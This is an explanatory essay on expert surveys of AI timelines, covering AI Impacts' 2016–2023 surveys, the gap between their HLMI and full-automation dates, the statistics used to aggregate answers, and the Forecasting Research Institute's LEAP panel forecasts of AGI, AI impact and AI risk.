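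In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Critics suspected that worried researchers had pushed this number up by responding more often. Grace's best check was to look at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and only about 10% of all respondents described those effects as a particular interest, so an excess of worried researchers cannot have produced the result.

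This check is convincing about the people who answered, but less so about those who did not. A researcher who considers talk of HLMI absurd may have thought little about it and be especially unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey about the future of AI. Removing the enthusiasts from the sample does not make up for the absence of such researchers. The check also concerns the probability of a catastrophe, so it is less informative about the date of HLMI, on which a person could have a strong opinion without worrying about risk.

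The Expert Survey on Progress in AI found that the median respondent in 2016, 2022 and 2023 gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Zhang and colleagues asked a very similar question of authors at two of the same conferences, with a slightly higher response rate, and got a median of 2%. The gap could come from differences in who responded, differences in how the surveys defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or many people's habit of answering such questions with round numbers.

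In 2024, AI Impacts invited people who declined the survey to explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did. Two of the 12 said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down or attention to distant risks at the expense of present ones. They resemble Dreyfus, who refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. Grace thinks such people are probably well under a tenth of nonrespondents, but 12 volunteers are too few to support any estimate.

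Some critics have also suspected the surveyors of wanting to please their funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to flatter anyone, and that about $100,000 of it went to respondents to reduce non-response bias. Readers can check the work themselves, because the team has published its questions and anonymised data, and registered its analysis plans before the 2023 survey.

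If most of the profession shares an optimistic bias, survey results will reflect it even if every author replies. Sarma and colleagues see this as a risk in expert surveys generally.

The change between surveys is probably more reliable than any single date. If people who expect HLMI late were equally reluctant to respond in 2022 and 2023, both forecasts would be too early by a similar amount, and the drop between them would be about the same. The true 50% year for all conference authors in 2023 could be quite different from 2047, but it was very likely earlier than it had been in 2022.

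Grace accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and suggests a way to measure more of it. The surveyors could offer a random group of researchers much more than $50. If many more of them responded, and their forecasts matched those of the people who responded for $50, the remaining non-respondents would be less worrying. If those who responded only for the larger payment expected HLMI decades later, AI Impacts would know roughly how far to correct its dates.

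## Why one 2023 survey gave both 2047 and 2116

The 2023 survey asked one randomly chosen group about HLMI and another about "full automation of labour". The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, based on 1,714 usable answers, and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116, based on 774. Changing the question therefore moved the date by 69 years, more than five times the shift in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

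### Two descriptions of nearly the same event

The two definitions differ mainly in one phrase. Both require machines to beat workers on quality and cost, but HLMI requires this at "every task" and full automation of labour in "all occupations". For both milestones, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

It is hard to see how these events could be decades apart. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, cutting, stitching and deciding when to stop. If machines can do all of these better and more cheaply, little seems to remain for the surgeon to do. HLMI therefore implies full automation, or something very close to it. A consistent person should consider full automation at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, unless they think jobs involve more than tasks.

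The combined forecasts have come out the other way round in every survey for which the team has published both. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which first reported the 2016 results, calls the two questions "logically similar".

| Survey | HLMI, 50% year | Full automation, 10% year | Full automation, 50% year | Gap between 50% years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
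| 2016 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two groups were randomly assigned, so they should have held similar opinions, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large in three surveys in a row. The statistics didn't create the gap either. Among people who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance, the median answer in 2023 was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 years away for full automation.

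Measuring in years exaggerates the difference, as it did for the shift between 2022 and 2023, because the curve for full automation rises only about half a percentage point a year around the end of this century. But the gap is also large in percentage points, since respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation a little under 20%.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Grace and colleagues say plainly that they do not know what causes the difference. They and their readers have several candidates.

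One possible explanation is that people picture different things when they read "task" and "occupation". To an AI researcher, a task may be translating a paragraph or writing a short program, the kind of thing researchers test AI systems on. An occupation covers all of a person's work, including the parts nobody has written down. In the earlier version of the paper, Grace and colleagues wrote that some people interviewed to test the survey questions may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task.

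Physical work is probably not the main reason, though. The surveyors asked the full-automation group to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Management and the arts were also in the top five. If respondents had mainly been worried about physical work, we would expect more of them to have named electricians and plumbers.

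That request could have pushed the dates later. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of a job that would be automated especially late and estimated a date for it. Someone who has just estimated that machines won't be able to replace psychotherapists for 80 years can't consistently expect every occupation to be automatable in 20. The HLMI group didn't do this exercise, so they may have answered from a general impression of how fast AI is progressing.

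If this is the reason, 2116 could be the more considered answer, because respondents had to look for the jobs that would be hardest to automate. But that search could also have led them to overestimate how hard jobs in general are to automate.

At least part of the gap appears even in forecasts for a single occupation, so the word "all" does not fully explain it. In 2016, respondents thought it would take 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, before machines had a 50% chance of being able to replace AI researchers. Their forecast for HLMI was 45 years. They therefore placed one occupation decades later than every task, even though AI research is presumably made up of tasks. The 2023 forecasts also placed AI researchers after HLMI.

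Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so people who feared a war or some other disaster had reason to give full automation a later date. That fear would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. To lower a 50% chance by 2047 to 20%, respondents would need to see a 60% chance that a disruption would prevent the milestone by then, since 50% × 40% = 20%.

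Finally, some respondents may have misread the question and forecast when employers would replace all workers with machines. Hospitals, licensing boards and trade unions could delay that for decades after the technology existed. The instructions ruled out this reading, but the team's interviews suggested that some people might answer that way anyway. If many did, 2047 is the better guide to when respondents thought machines would be able to do the work.

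The surveyors assigned the questions at random, so we can be confident that something about the questions caused the gap. We can't tell which feature, because the two sets of questions differed in several ways. The surveyors also didn't ask anyone both questions, so we don't know whether people would defend two dates 69 years apart or revise one when they noticed the difference. A future survey could separate some of the explanations by asking one random group about full automation without first asking about particular jobs, and adding the condition about disruption for another group. The results still wouldn't show which date is closer to the truth.

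### Asking for a year or for a probability

The surveyors also varied the form of the question. Half of the respondents got fixed-probabilities questions, and the other half got fixed-years questions, which asked for the chance within 10, 20 and usually 50 years. Each person got the same format throughout.

The fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040, while the fixed-years group put the 50% point 34 years away, in 2057. The published year of 2047 is a blend of these two forecasts. The question format should not have mattered, because someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2043 should name 2043 when asked for the 50% year and say 50% when asked about 2043.

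Adamczewski gives an example from the question about retail salespeople. When the surveyors asked for the year by which automation had a 50% chance of happening, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier. When they asked other respondents for the probability of automation by 2043, the median answer was 50%, so roughly half of that group put the chance at 50% or less. Such doubt was much less common in the first group, where only about 15% named a later year.

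The median answers below show both effects before any curve-fitting.

| What the surveyors asked for | HLMI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

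The two cells are blank because an earlier survey mistakenly used 40 years instead of 50 for HLMI, and the team kept the error so that results would be comparable across surveys.

Together, wording and format make a large difference to the answers. Under one combination, a typical respondent gave human-level machines a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while under another, a typical respondent from the same population gave them a 10% chance within 50 years.

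Fixed-years questions produced later dates in all three surveys. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts. Grace and colleagues found that earlier forecasting research had documented such differences but offered no clear guidance, so they weighted the two formats equally. That is reasonable, but it means 2047 depends partly on their choice of weights. If they had used only fixed-probabilities questions, as Müller and Bostrom did, they would have reported a date seven years earlier.

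These are framing effects, changes in people's answers that come from how a question is asked rather than from its subject. Grace and colleagues treat them as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They also mention a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the form of the question. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of other rare events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, since they are used to working with numbers.

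A framing effect matters less when comparing surveys over time. According to AI Impacts, the team noticed early on that answers were sensitive to framing, and has kept every version of the questions since. If fixed-years questions lead people to give later dates by a similar amount each time, the effect mostly cancels out between surveys. The forecast dates for both milestones moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, although the date for full automation had moved later between 2016 and 2022.

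### From three answers to one curve

To turn thousands of separate answers into a single date, the team starts with the three points that each respondent supplied: (*t*₁, *p*₁), (*t*₂, *p*₂) and (*t*₃, *p*₃), where *p* is the chance that the milestone arrives within *t* years.

Next, the team draws a smooth curve through or near those points, using a family of curves called the gamma distribution. The chance of arrival within *t* years is

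*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫ *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*, with *x* running from 0 to *t*/*θ*.

The number *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For each respondent, a computer finds the *k* and *θ* that make the total squared error as small as possible:

(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))².

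The team then averages all *n* respondents' curves, year by year:

*F*_average(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*.

The published 50% year is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%. It can be far from the average of the respondents' own 50% years.

Suppose there are only two respondents. Person A thinks the chance of arrival within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/10), and person B thinks it is 1 − 2^(−*t*/100). (Both are gamma curves with *k* = 1.) A's 50% point is 10 years away and B's is 100 years away.

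| Years from now | Person A | Person B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 26 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 55 | 98% | 32% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% | 75% |

The average curve reaches 50% after about 26 years, when 2^(−*t*/10) + 2^(−*t*/100) = 1. The mean of the two people's 50% points is 55 years, more than twice as long.

The average curve reaches 50% early because A soon becomes nearly certain. By year 26, A's 84% contributes 42 points to the average, so B needs to contribute only eight. The distance to B's 50% point has little effect. If it were 1,000 years away instead of 100, the average curve would reach 50% after about 49 years, whereas the mean of the two 50% points would jump to 505. If B thought the milestone would never arrive, the average curve would approach 50% but never reach it.

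Averaging the curves makes sense for someone who has to act on a probability. A planner who trusts A and B equally should give arrival within 26 years a 50% chance. Averaging the dates makes more sense if A and B are making noisy estimates of the same quantity, as the visitors to Galton's cattle show were, because errors in opposite directions can then cancel. Unlike the average curve, it also describes the average respondent's own middle date.

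With real answers, though, the average date is useless, because each "never" counts as 100 million years and a few people named enormous numbers. The mean answer for when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing was 1,310 years away, but the median was 20. For full automation, the mean was about 784,000 years. The average curve avoids this problem because a person who expects the milestone in a million years and one who expects it in 100 million both add almost nothing to its chance this century.

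Sceptics still affect the top of the average curve. If a fifth of respondents think full automation has almost no chance of happening for centuries, the average can't rise above about 80% in that time, even if everyone else is certain it will happen. Using the original method, Adamczewski found that the forecast for full automation does not reach 80% until 2843.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data at the end of 2024, using new code that anyone can run. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a December 2024 AI Impacts blog post by Ben Weinstein-Raun, announces these results and the code but does not contain a second analysis.

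The most consequential change was to pool the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast. Fewer people had answered about occupations, so Adamczewski drew repeatedly from their answers until both questions had equal weight. The pooled forecast gives a 50% chance by 2073.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
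| Full automation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's rerun of the original method puts full automation at 2110 rather than the paper's 2116.)

Adamczewski argues that most people will remember only one number, and that publishing two lets them choose the one they like. Of the first 20 papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The team already blends fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so it would be odd for them to object to blending in principle.

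But pooling does not explain why the two questions got such different answers. If people misread the question about occupations as one about adoption, then 2073 mixes a forecast of what machines can do with a forecast of what employers will do. If thinking through particular jobs made people more realistic, the pooled date is too early. Pooling is a sensible compromise for someone who doesn't know which explanation is right, but Adamczewski is only moderately confident that it is an improvement.

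Adamczewski also replaced the average curve with a median curve, which takes the middle respondent's probability in each year. This change accounts for much of the difference at the two ends of the forecast. Pooling alone could not have produced an 80% year of 2103, because an average of the two original curves must lie between them, and neither reaches 80% before 2110. In 2110 that average would be 65%, halfway between the curves' values of 80% and 50%. A rough interpolation from the published figures puts the average at 20% in about 2037, eleven years before the median curve reaches that level, and at 50% in the 2070s. The choice between mean and median therefore has little effect on the pooled 50% year, but it matters a great deal to anyone planning for early arrival.

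The two curves differ because the answers are lopsided. Most respondents gave full automation a very low chance by 2060, while a minority gave it a high one, which lifts the mean well above the median. By 2080 and 2100, opinion splits into a large group near 0% and another near 100%, so a combined figure in the middle describes few people's views. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is the better choice, and picked it mainly because taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability.

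There was also a case for taking the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities. If two people give chances of 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5%. If the first person lowers their estimate tenfold, to 0.1%, the average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use this method because many respondents' curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single such answer can force the combined figure to the same extreme.

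The remaining numerical change concerned the gamma curves. Each curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a person's three points exactly but usually not the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000.

Squared error treats this as a small mistake, no worse than recording 60% for someone who said 50%. Adamczewski prefers a measure called log loss, which for each point is

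−[*p* ln *F*(*t*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *F*(*t*))].

Relative to a perfect fit, log loss penalises a curve that turns a respondent's 90% into 99.98% about 26 times as heavily as one that turns 50% into 60%. Adamczewski informally estimated that the original method fitted more than 15% of respondents extremely badly. He also tried curves that pass through all three points. Neither log loss nor these curves noticeably changed the combined forecast, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. The choice of gamma curves therefore can't explain the gap between 2047 and 2116.

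### What to ask about a quoted survey date

To interpret the claim that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047", a reader first needs to know the exact milestone and whether the same survey included a similar one. This survey did, and the forecast for that similar milestone was 2116. It also helps to know when the respondents answered, whether they gave years or probabilities, and how the analysts combined the answers.

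Quoting only the year with a 50% chance also leaves out most of the forecast. Adamczewski recommends quoting two points on the curve instead, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 for the pooled data. For HLMI alone, the 10% chance by 2027 may matter more than the 50% chance by 2047 to someone worried about being unprepared.

Respondents also disagreed widely. In the pooled data, the middle half of respondents gave full automation of tasks or occupations chances ranging from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. The survey's original charts can make this disagreement look much smaller, because they show a narrow band labelled as a 95% confidence interval. That band shows the precision of the estimated average opinion, and it gets narrower as more people respond, even if they disagree just as much. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost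 the entire chart.

In October 2023, researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Other researchers in the survey, who were asked about every occupation instead, gave 2116 as the date for a 50% chance. Individuals in both groups disagreed widely.

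## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts repeated its survey several times, but it invited whoever had published recently, so the respondents were largely different people each time. When the combined date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, nobody could tell which individuals had changed their minds or by how much. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP. The institute sends the panel five or six questions about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years.

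### What a standing panel adds

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the panel's design and first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They know of only one earlier attempt to follow individual AI experts over time, in which researchers matched some later respondents to their 2016 answers.

Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. One expert thought that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five. Another called the previous three years "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems. The two disagree about past progress as well as the future, which forecast dates alone would not have shown.

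Most of the questions have answers that can be checked within a few years, such as the share of American electricity that AI will use in 2030. The institute pays prizes for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. One common rule sets the penalty equal to the square of the error. If a panelist thinks an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% brings an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while reporting 90% raises it to 0.25. Respondents to the 2023 conference survey, by contrast, could claim the same $50 whatever they wrote.

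These incentives are much weaker for AGI forecasts, since nobody will know in 2028 who was right about 2050. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare panelists' accuracy on short-range questions with their long-range views, which might show whose views to trust. This is sensible, but someone who is good at predicting next year's electricity use could still be poor at predicting when AGI will arrive.

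### Who is on the panel

The institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so it looked well beyond AI researchers. It also recruited superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. The numbers below are for people who completed at least one of the first three surveys.

| Group | People | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, and others are highly cited younger researchers |
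| AI industry staff | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Many work at think tanks such as RAND and Brookings |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Most ranked in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament |
| Public | About 1,400 | Mostly people who had put a lot of effort into earlier studies |

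The institute gives the four kinds of expert equal weight, so economists and policy researchers together account for half of every expert result. The panel's "median expert" is therefore a different sort of person from the median respondent in the conference surveys.

Joining the panel takes more commitment than answering one questionnaire. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, for which the institute pays about $167, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Of the about 4,000 people on the institute's recruiting lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey. The rate was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for industry staff. The other 59 experts presumably joined in other ways, for example after being recommended by people already invited.

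People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many members worry about risks from AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both gaps, and their main results barely changed. This is reassuring about the mix of respondents, but reweighting assumes that the laboratory staff who joined think like those who declined, which nobody can check, as with the conference surveys.

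### The AGI forecast of spring 2026

The institute put its AGI question in the panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional (judged by performance in 2025) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that such people do.
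- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

To meet the standard for accountancy, the system would have to beat an accountant who is better than nine out of ten colleagues. If that accountant's work cost $60 an hour, the system could cost up to $300 for the same work. It would not need a robot body. Because the definition includes the word "every", a single office job in which good professionals still outperformed the system would be enough to delay AGI. A system that a laboratory kept to itself would not count.

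A footnote in the same post describes the milestone differently, as a commercial system outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, and the footnote sets no limit on cost. Panelists probably used the more detailed two-part definition, but the discrepancy adds some doubt.

The institute asked panelists for the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, assuming it did, the years by which it would have a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of having arrived. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The median years, assuming it does arrive by then, were 2039, 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their year for a 50% chance was slightly earlier, at 2047.

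The median forecast of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the median expert sees a one in five chance that it won't. To get the overall chance of AGI by each year, we have to multiply the conditional chance by 80%. People will naturally leave out the condition and say "experts expect AGI by 2050". The institute's own heading comes close to this, giving 2050 as the median forecast without stating the condition.

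| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | About 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | About 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | About 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the experts think AGI has a less than 50% chance of arriving by 2050. If the cumulative chance rises linearly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

The last column is an approximation because it multiplies two medians. The panelist who gave the median answer to the first question may not have given the median answer to the second. The three invented panelists below illustrate this.

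| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Chloe | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median panelist's overall chance is 27%. Chloe's combination would make sense for someone who thinks that today's methods will either reach AGI fairly soon or fail altogether. With other numbers, multiplying the medians could give a figure that is too low instead. The institute could avoid the error by multiplying each person's answers together before taking the median.

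The 2023 conference survey's date of 2047 for HLMI allows for the possibility that HLMI never arrives, so the panel's comparable year is about 2057 rather than 2050. The panel therefore looks more cautious than the 2023 respondents, even though it answered two and a half years later and its milestone leaves out physical work. Possible reasons are that half of the panel's weight comes from outside AI, that the institute reports medians instead of averaging curves, and that its definition refers to "occupations", a word that went with much later dates in the 2023 survey.

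### Forecasting a vote instead of an event

Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI had arrived, which is different from forecasting its actual arrival. No official statistic will ever record whether a machine outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every office job, so somebody has to judge, and a vote is a reasonable method.

The two forecasts can still differ. A panelist who expects AGI in 2046 but thinks colleagues will argue about it for four years should answer 2050. It is also unclear who would be voting by then, because the institute has committed to only three years of surveys.

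The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (December 2025), shows how a vote can distort a probability. Suppose a panelist gives an event a 23% chance. The panelist also thinks the panel would recognise the event 90% of the time if it happened, and would wrongly declare that it had happened 20% of the time if it didn't. The chance of a vote in favour is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

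The distortion is probably small for the AGI question. If someone gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100 and has the same doubts about the panel, the chance of a vote in favour is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. The distortion is much larger for events that panelists consider unlikely, because there are many more ways for the panel to wrongly declare that they happened. The question titotal was writing about was of this kind.

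### The dispute over the scenarios for 2030

In the first survey, in the summer of 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the slow scenario, it is a useful assistant that rarely solves hard problems in new ways. When Murphy and colleagues published the results in November, they reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. They used the 23% as evidence that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for instance, had said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

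But the institute had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed this out on an online forum in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, and compared the mistake to reading a forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote as a 55% chance that he will win.

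It is even harder to infer a panelist's belief from a predicted share of votes than from a predicted chance of a majority. Suppose a panelist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% otherwise. If this panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the average share to expect is 36%. That is the best answer if the institute scores by squared error, as titotal reports. A panelist with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

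So the published 23% could reflect different beliefs, depending on how panelists read the question. Many probably misread it as a request for a probability. The scenarios were more than three pages long, with no reminder of the question at the end, and titotal mentions a superforecaster on the panel who admitted to misreading it. If most panelists made this mistake, the original report was roughly right by accident, but nobody can now tell how many did.

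After exchanges with both critics, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It also agreed to restore the words "best matching", which it had left out when reporting the results. The words matter because someone who expects progress even slower than the slow scenario would still have to choose "slow" as the nearest option.

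The institute still defends asking about votes because it can score a forecast of a vote, whereas people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, adds that the method separates a panelist's own stubborn opinion from what their peers think. titotal argues that one question can't do that. Someone who expects the panel to judge well and gives rapid progress a 50% chance would answer 50%, and so would someone who thinks the panel will choose at random. It would be better to ask panelists for their own probabilities and, separately, for a forecast of the vote. Karger also objects that the error has no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which has several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that the rest of the report stands, but considers this question one of the few about AI progress as a whole.

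Bouchard's original complaint, which is still unresolved, was that calling the scenario "slow" encourages people to expect more progress than they otherwise would. The slow scenario already includes a good deal of progress, such as AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes. Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032, although their question had stricter conditions. One of the report's authors replied that some people considered the slow scenario already achieved, and that other questions in the survey cover a wider range of outcomes.

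By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so the objection is now stronger for the robots than for the software. Whether the labels influenced the panel is a separate question. The institute could have tested this by giving a random half of the panelists a slow scenario in which AI hardly improves. It says it is running experiments on framing in later surveys.

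The AGI question of spring 2026 avoids the confusion about vote shares, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

### How the same people changed their minds

The AGI question was new in the eighth survey, so there are no earlier answers to compare. But the institute also repeated a question from the first survey, nine months earlier, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

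The average expected levels below are for people who answered both times, among them 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts' average forecast rose by only a fifth of a level, but many individual forecasts changed more. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, and 11% lowered it by more than a full level. Surveying different people each time would have shown the small rise but not most of these individual changes. Some of the change is probably noise, since few people remember what they wrote nine months earlier, and a person might divide 100% among the levels slightly differently on another day. If the percentages refer to the 264 experts and superforecasters, about 40 people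 raised their forecasts by more than a level and 29 lowered them by that much, a difference that could be due to chance. The averages are better evidence of a real shift because they also include the smaller changes.

Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did. In 2025 they had expected slightly less progress than the experts on most questions. By the spring of 2026 their forecasts of AI's impact were nearly the same as the experts', and their median year for AGI was three years earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says they had underestimated AI more than the experts had, which may explain the larger shift.

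The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "decade" to "century".

These changes are small compared with the 13-year drop in the predicted date for HLMI between 2022 and 2023. The comparison is loose, though, because this question is about AI's effects on society by a fixed date. A panelist could become much more confident about AGI in the 2030s and still think that hospitals, courts and schools will be slow to change.

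### Uncertainty and disagreement

On many questions, the institute asks each expert for a range as well as a middle estimate, so we can compare how unsure each expert is with how much the experts disagree.

Murphy and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each person's answers and pool all the distributions into one. They then split the variance of the pooled distribution, a measure of its spread, into two parts:

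total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of American work hours in 2030 and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each forecast has a variance of 10² = 100, so the average variance is 100. The two means are each 10 points from their average of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is 200, half from individual uncertainty and half from disagreement.

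In the experts' actual answers to all the questions of this kind in the first three surveys, individual uncertainty made up 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts made up 51%. On work hours in 2030, the middle half of the experts' central estimates ran from 9% to 30%, while a typical expert's own range for the middle half of outcomes ran from 9% to 28%.

A single expert will therefore tend to give too narrow a range, even if the expert is honest about being unsure. One typical expert's standard deviation would be about 70% of the panel's, since standard deviation is the square root of variance (√0.49 = 0.7). The even split may also overstate how much of the variance comes from disagreement, because people tend to make their own ranges too narrow, as Morgan found. If the panelists did so, individual uncertainty should make up more than half.

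The split varies by question. Disagreement accounted for 59% of the variance on the question of AI's share of sales of newly approved drugs in 2030. The institute calculated the overall split before it asked about AGI, so that split may not apply to AGI dates, on which experts may disagree far more.

An expert's profession does little to predict which side they will take. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and few were statistically significant. With about 70 people in most groups, the panel could miss a moderate difference, but most of the disagreement must be within each profession. Müller and Bostrom, by contrast, found that AGI researchers gave dates eight to ten years earlier than everyone else. The panel doesn't separate out AGI researchers, so the two results are compatible.

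### Forecasts that assume fast or slow progress

In the summer of 2026, the institute asked panelists to forecast what would follow if AI progress by 2030 was slow or rapid. These surveys did not produce a new date for AGI, so the spring forecast appears to be the panel's latest.

The ninth survey, in May and June, was about risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Calculating an overall risk from these figures would require the probability of each scenario, and the disputed 23% is not a safe basis for that. Faster progress also doesn't account for the whole gap between 2% and 10%. A panelist may think that rapid progress would happen mainly in a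 world where governments had failed to regulate AI, and such a world could be more dangerous for other reasons too.

The tenth survey, in June and July, was about benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical work by 2030. These economies grew by about 2% a year in the past two decades. At 5%, an economy doubles in about 14 years instead of 35, which is extraordinary by recent standards but modest for twenty years after AI reaches that level. The median expert gave only a one in ten chance of growth reaching 10%.

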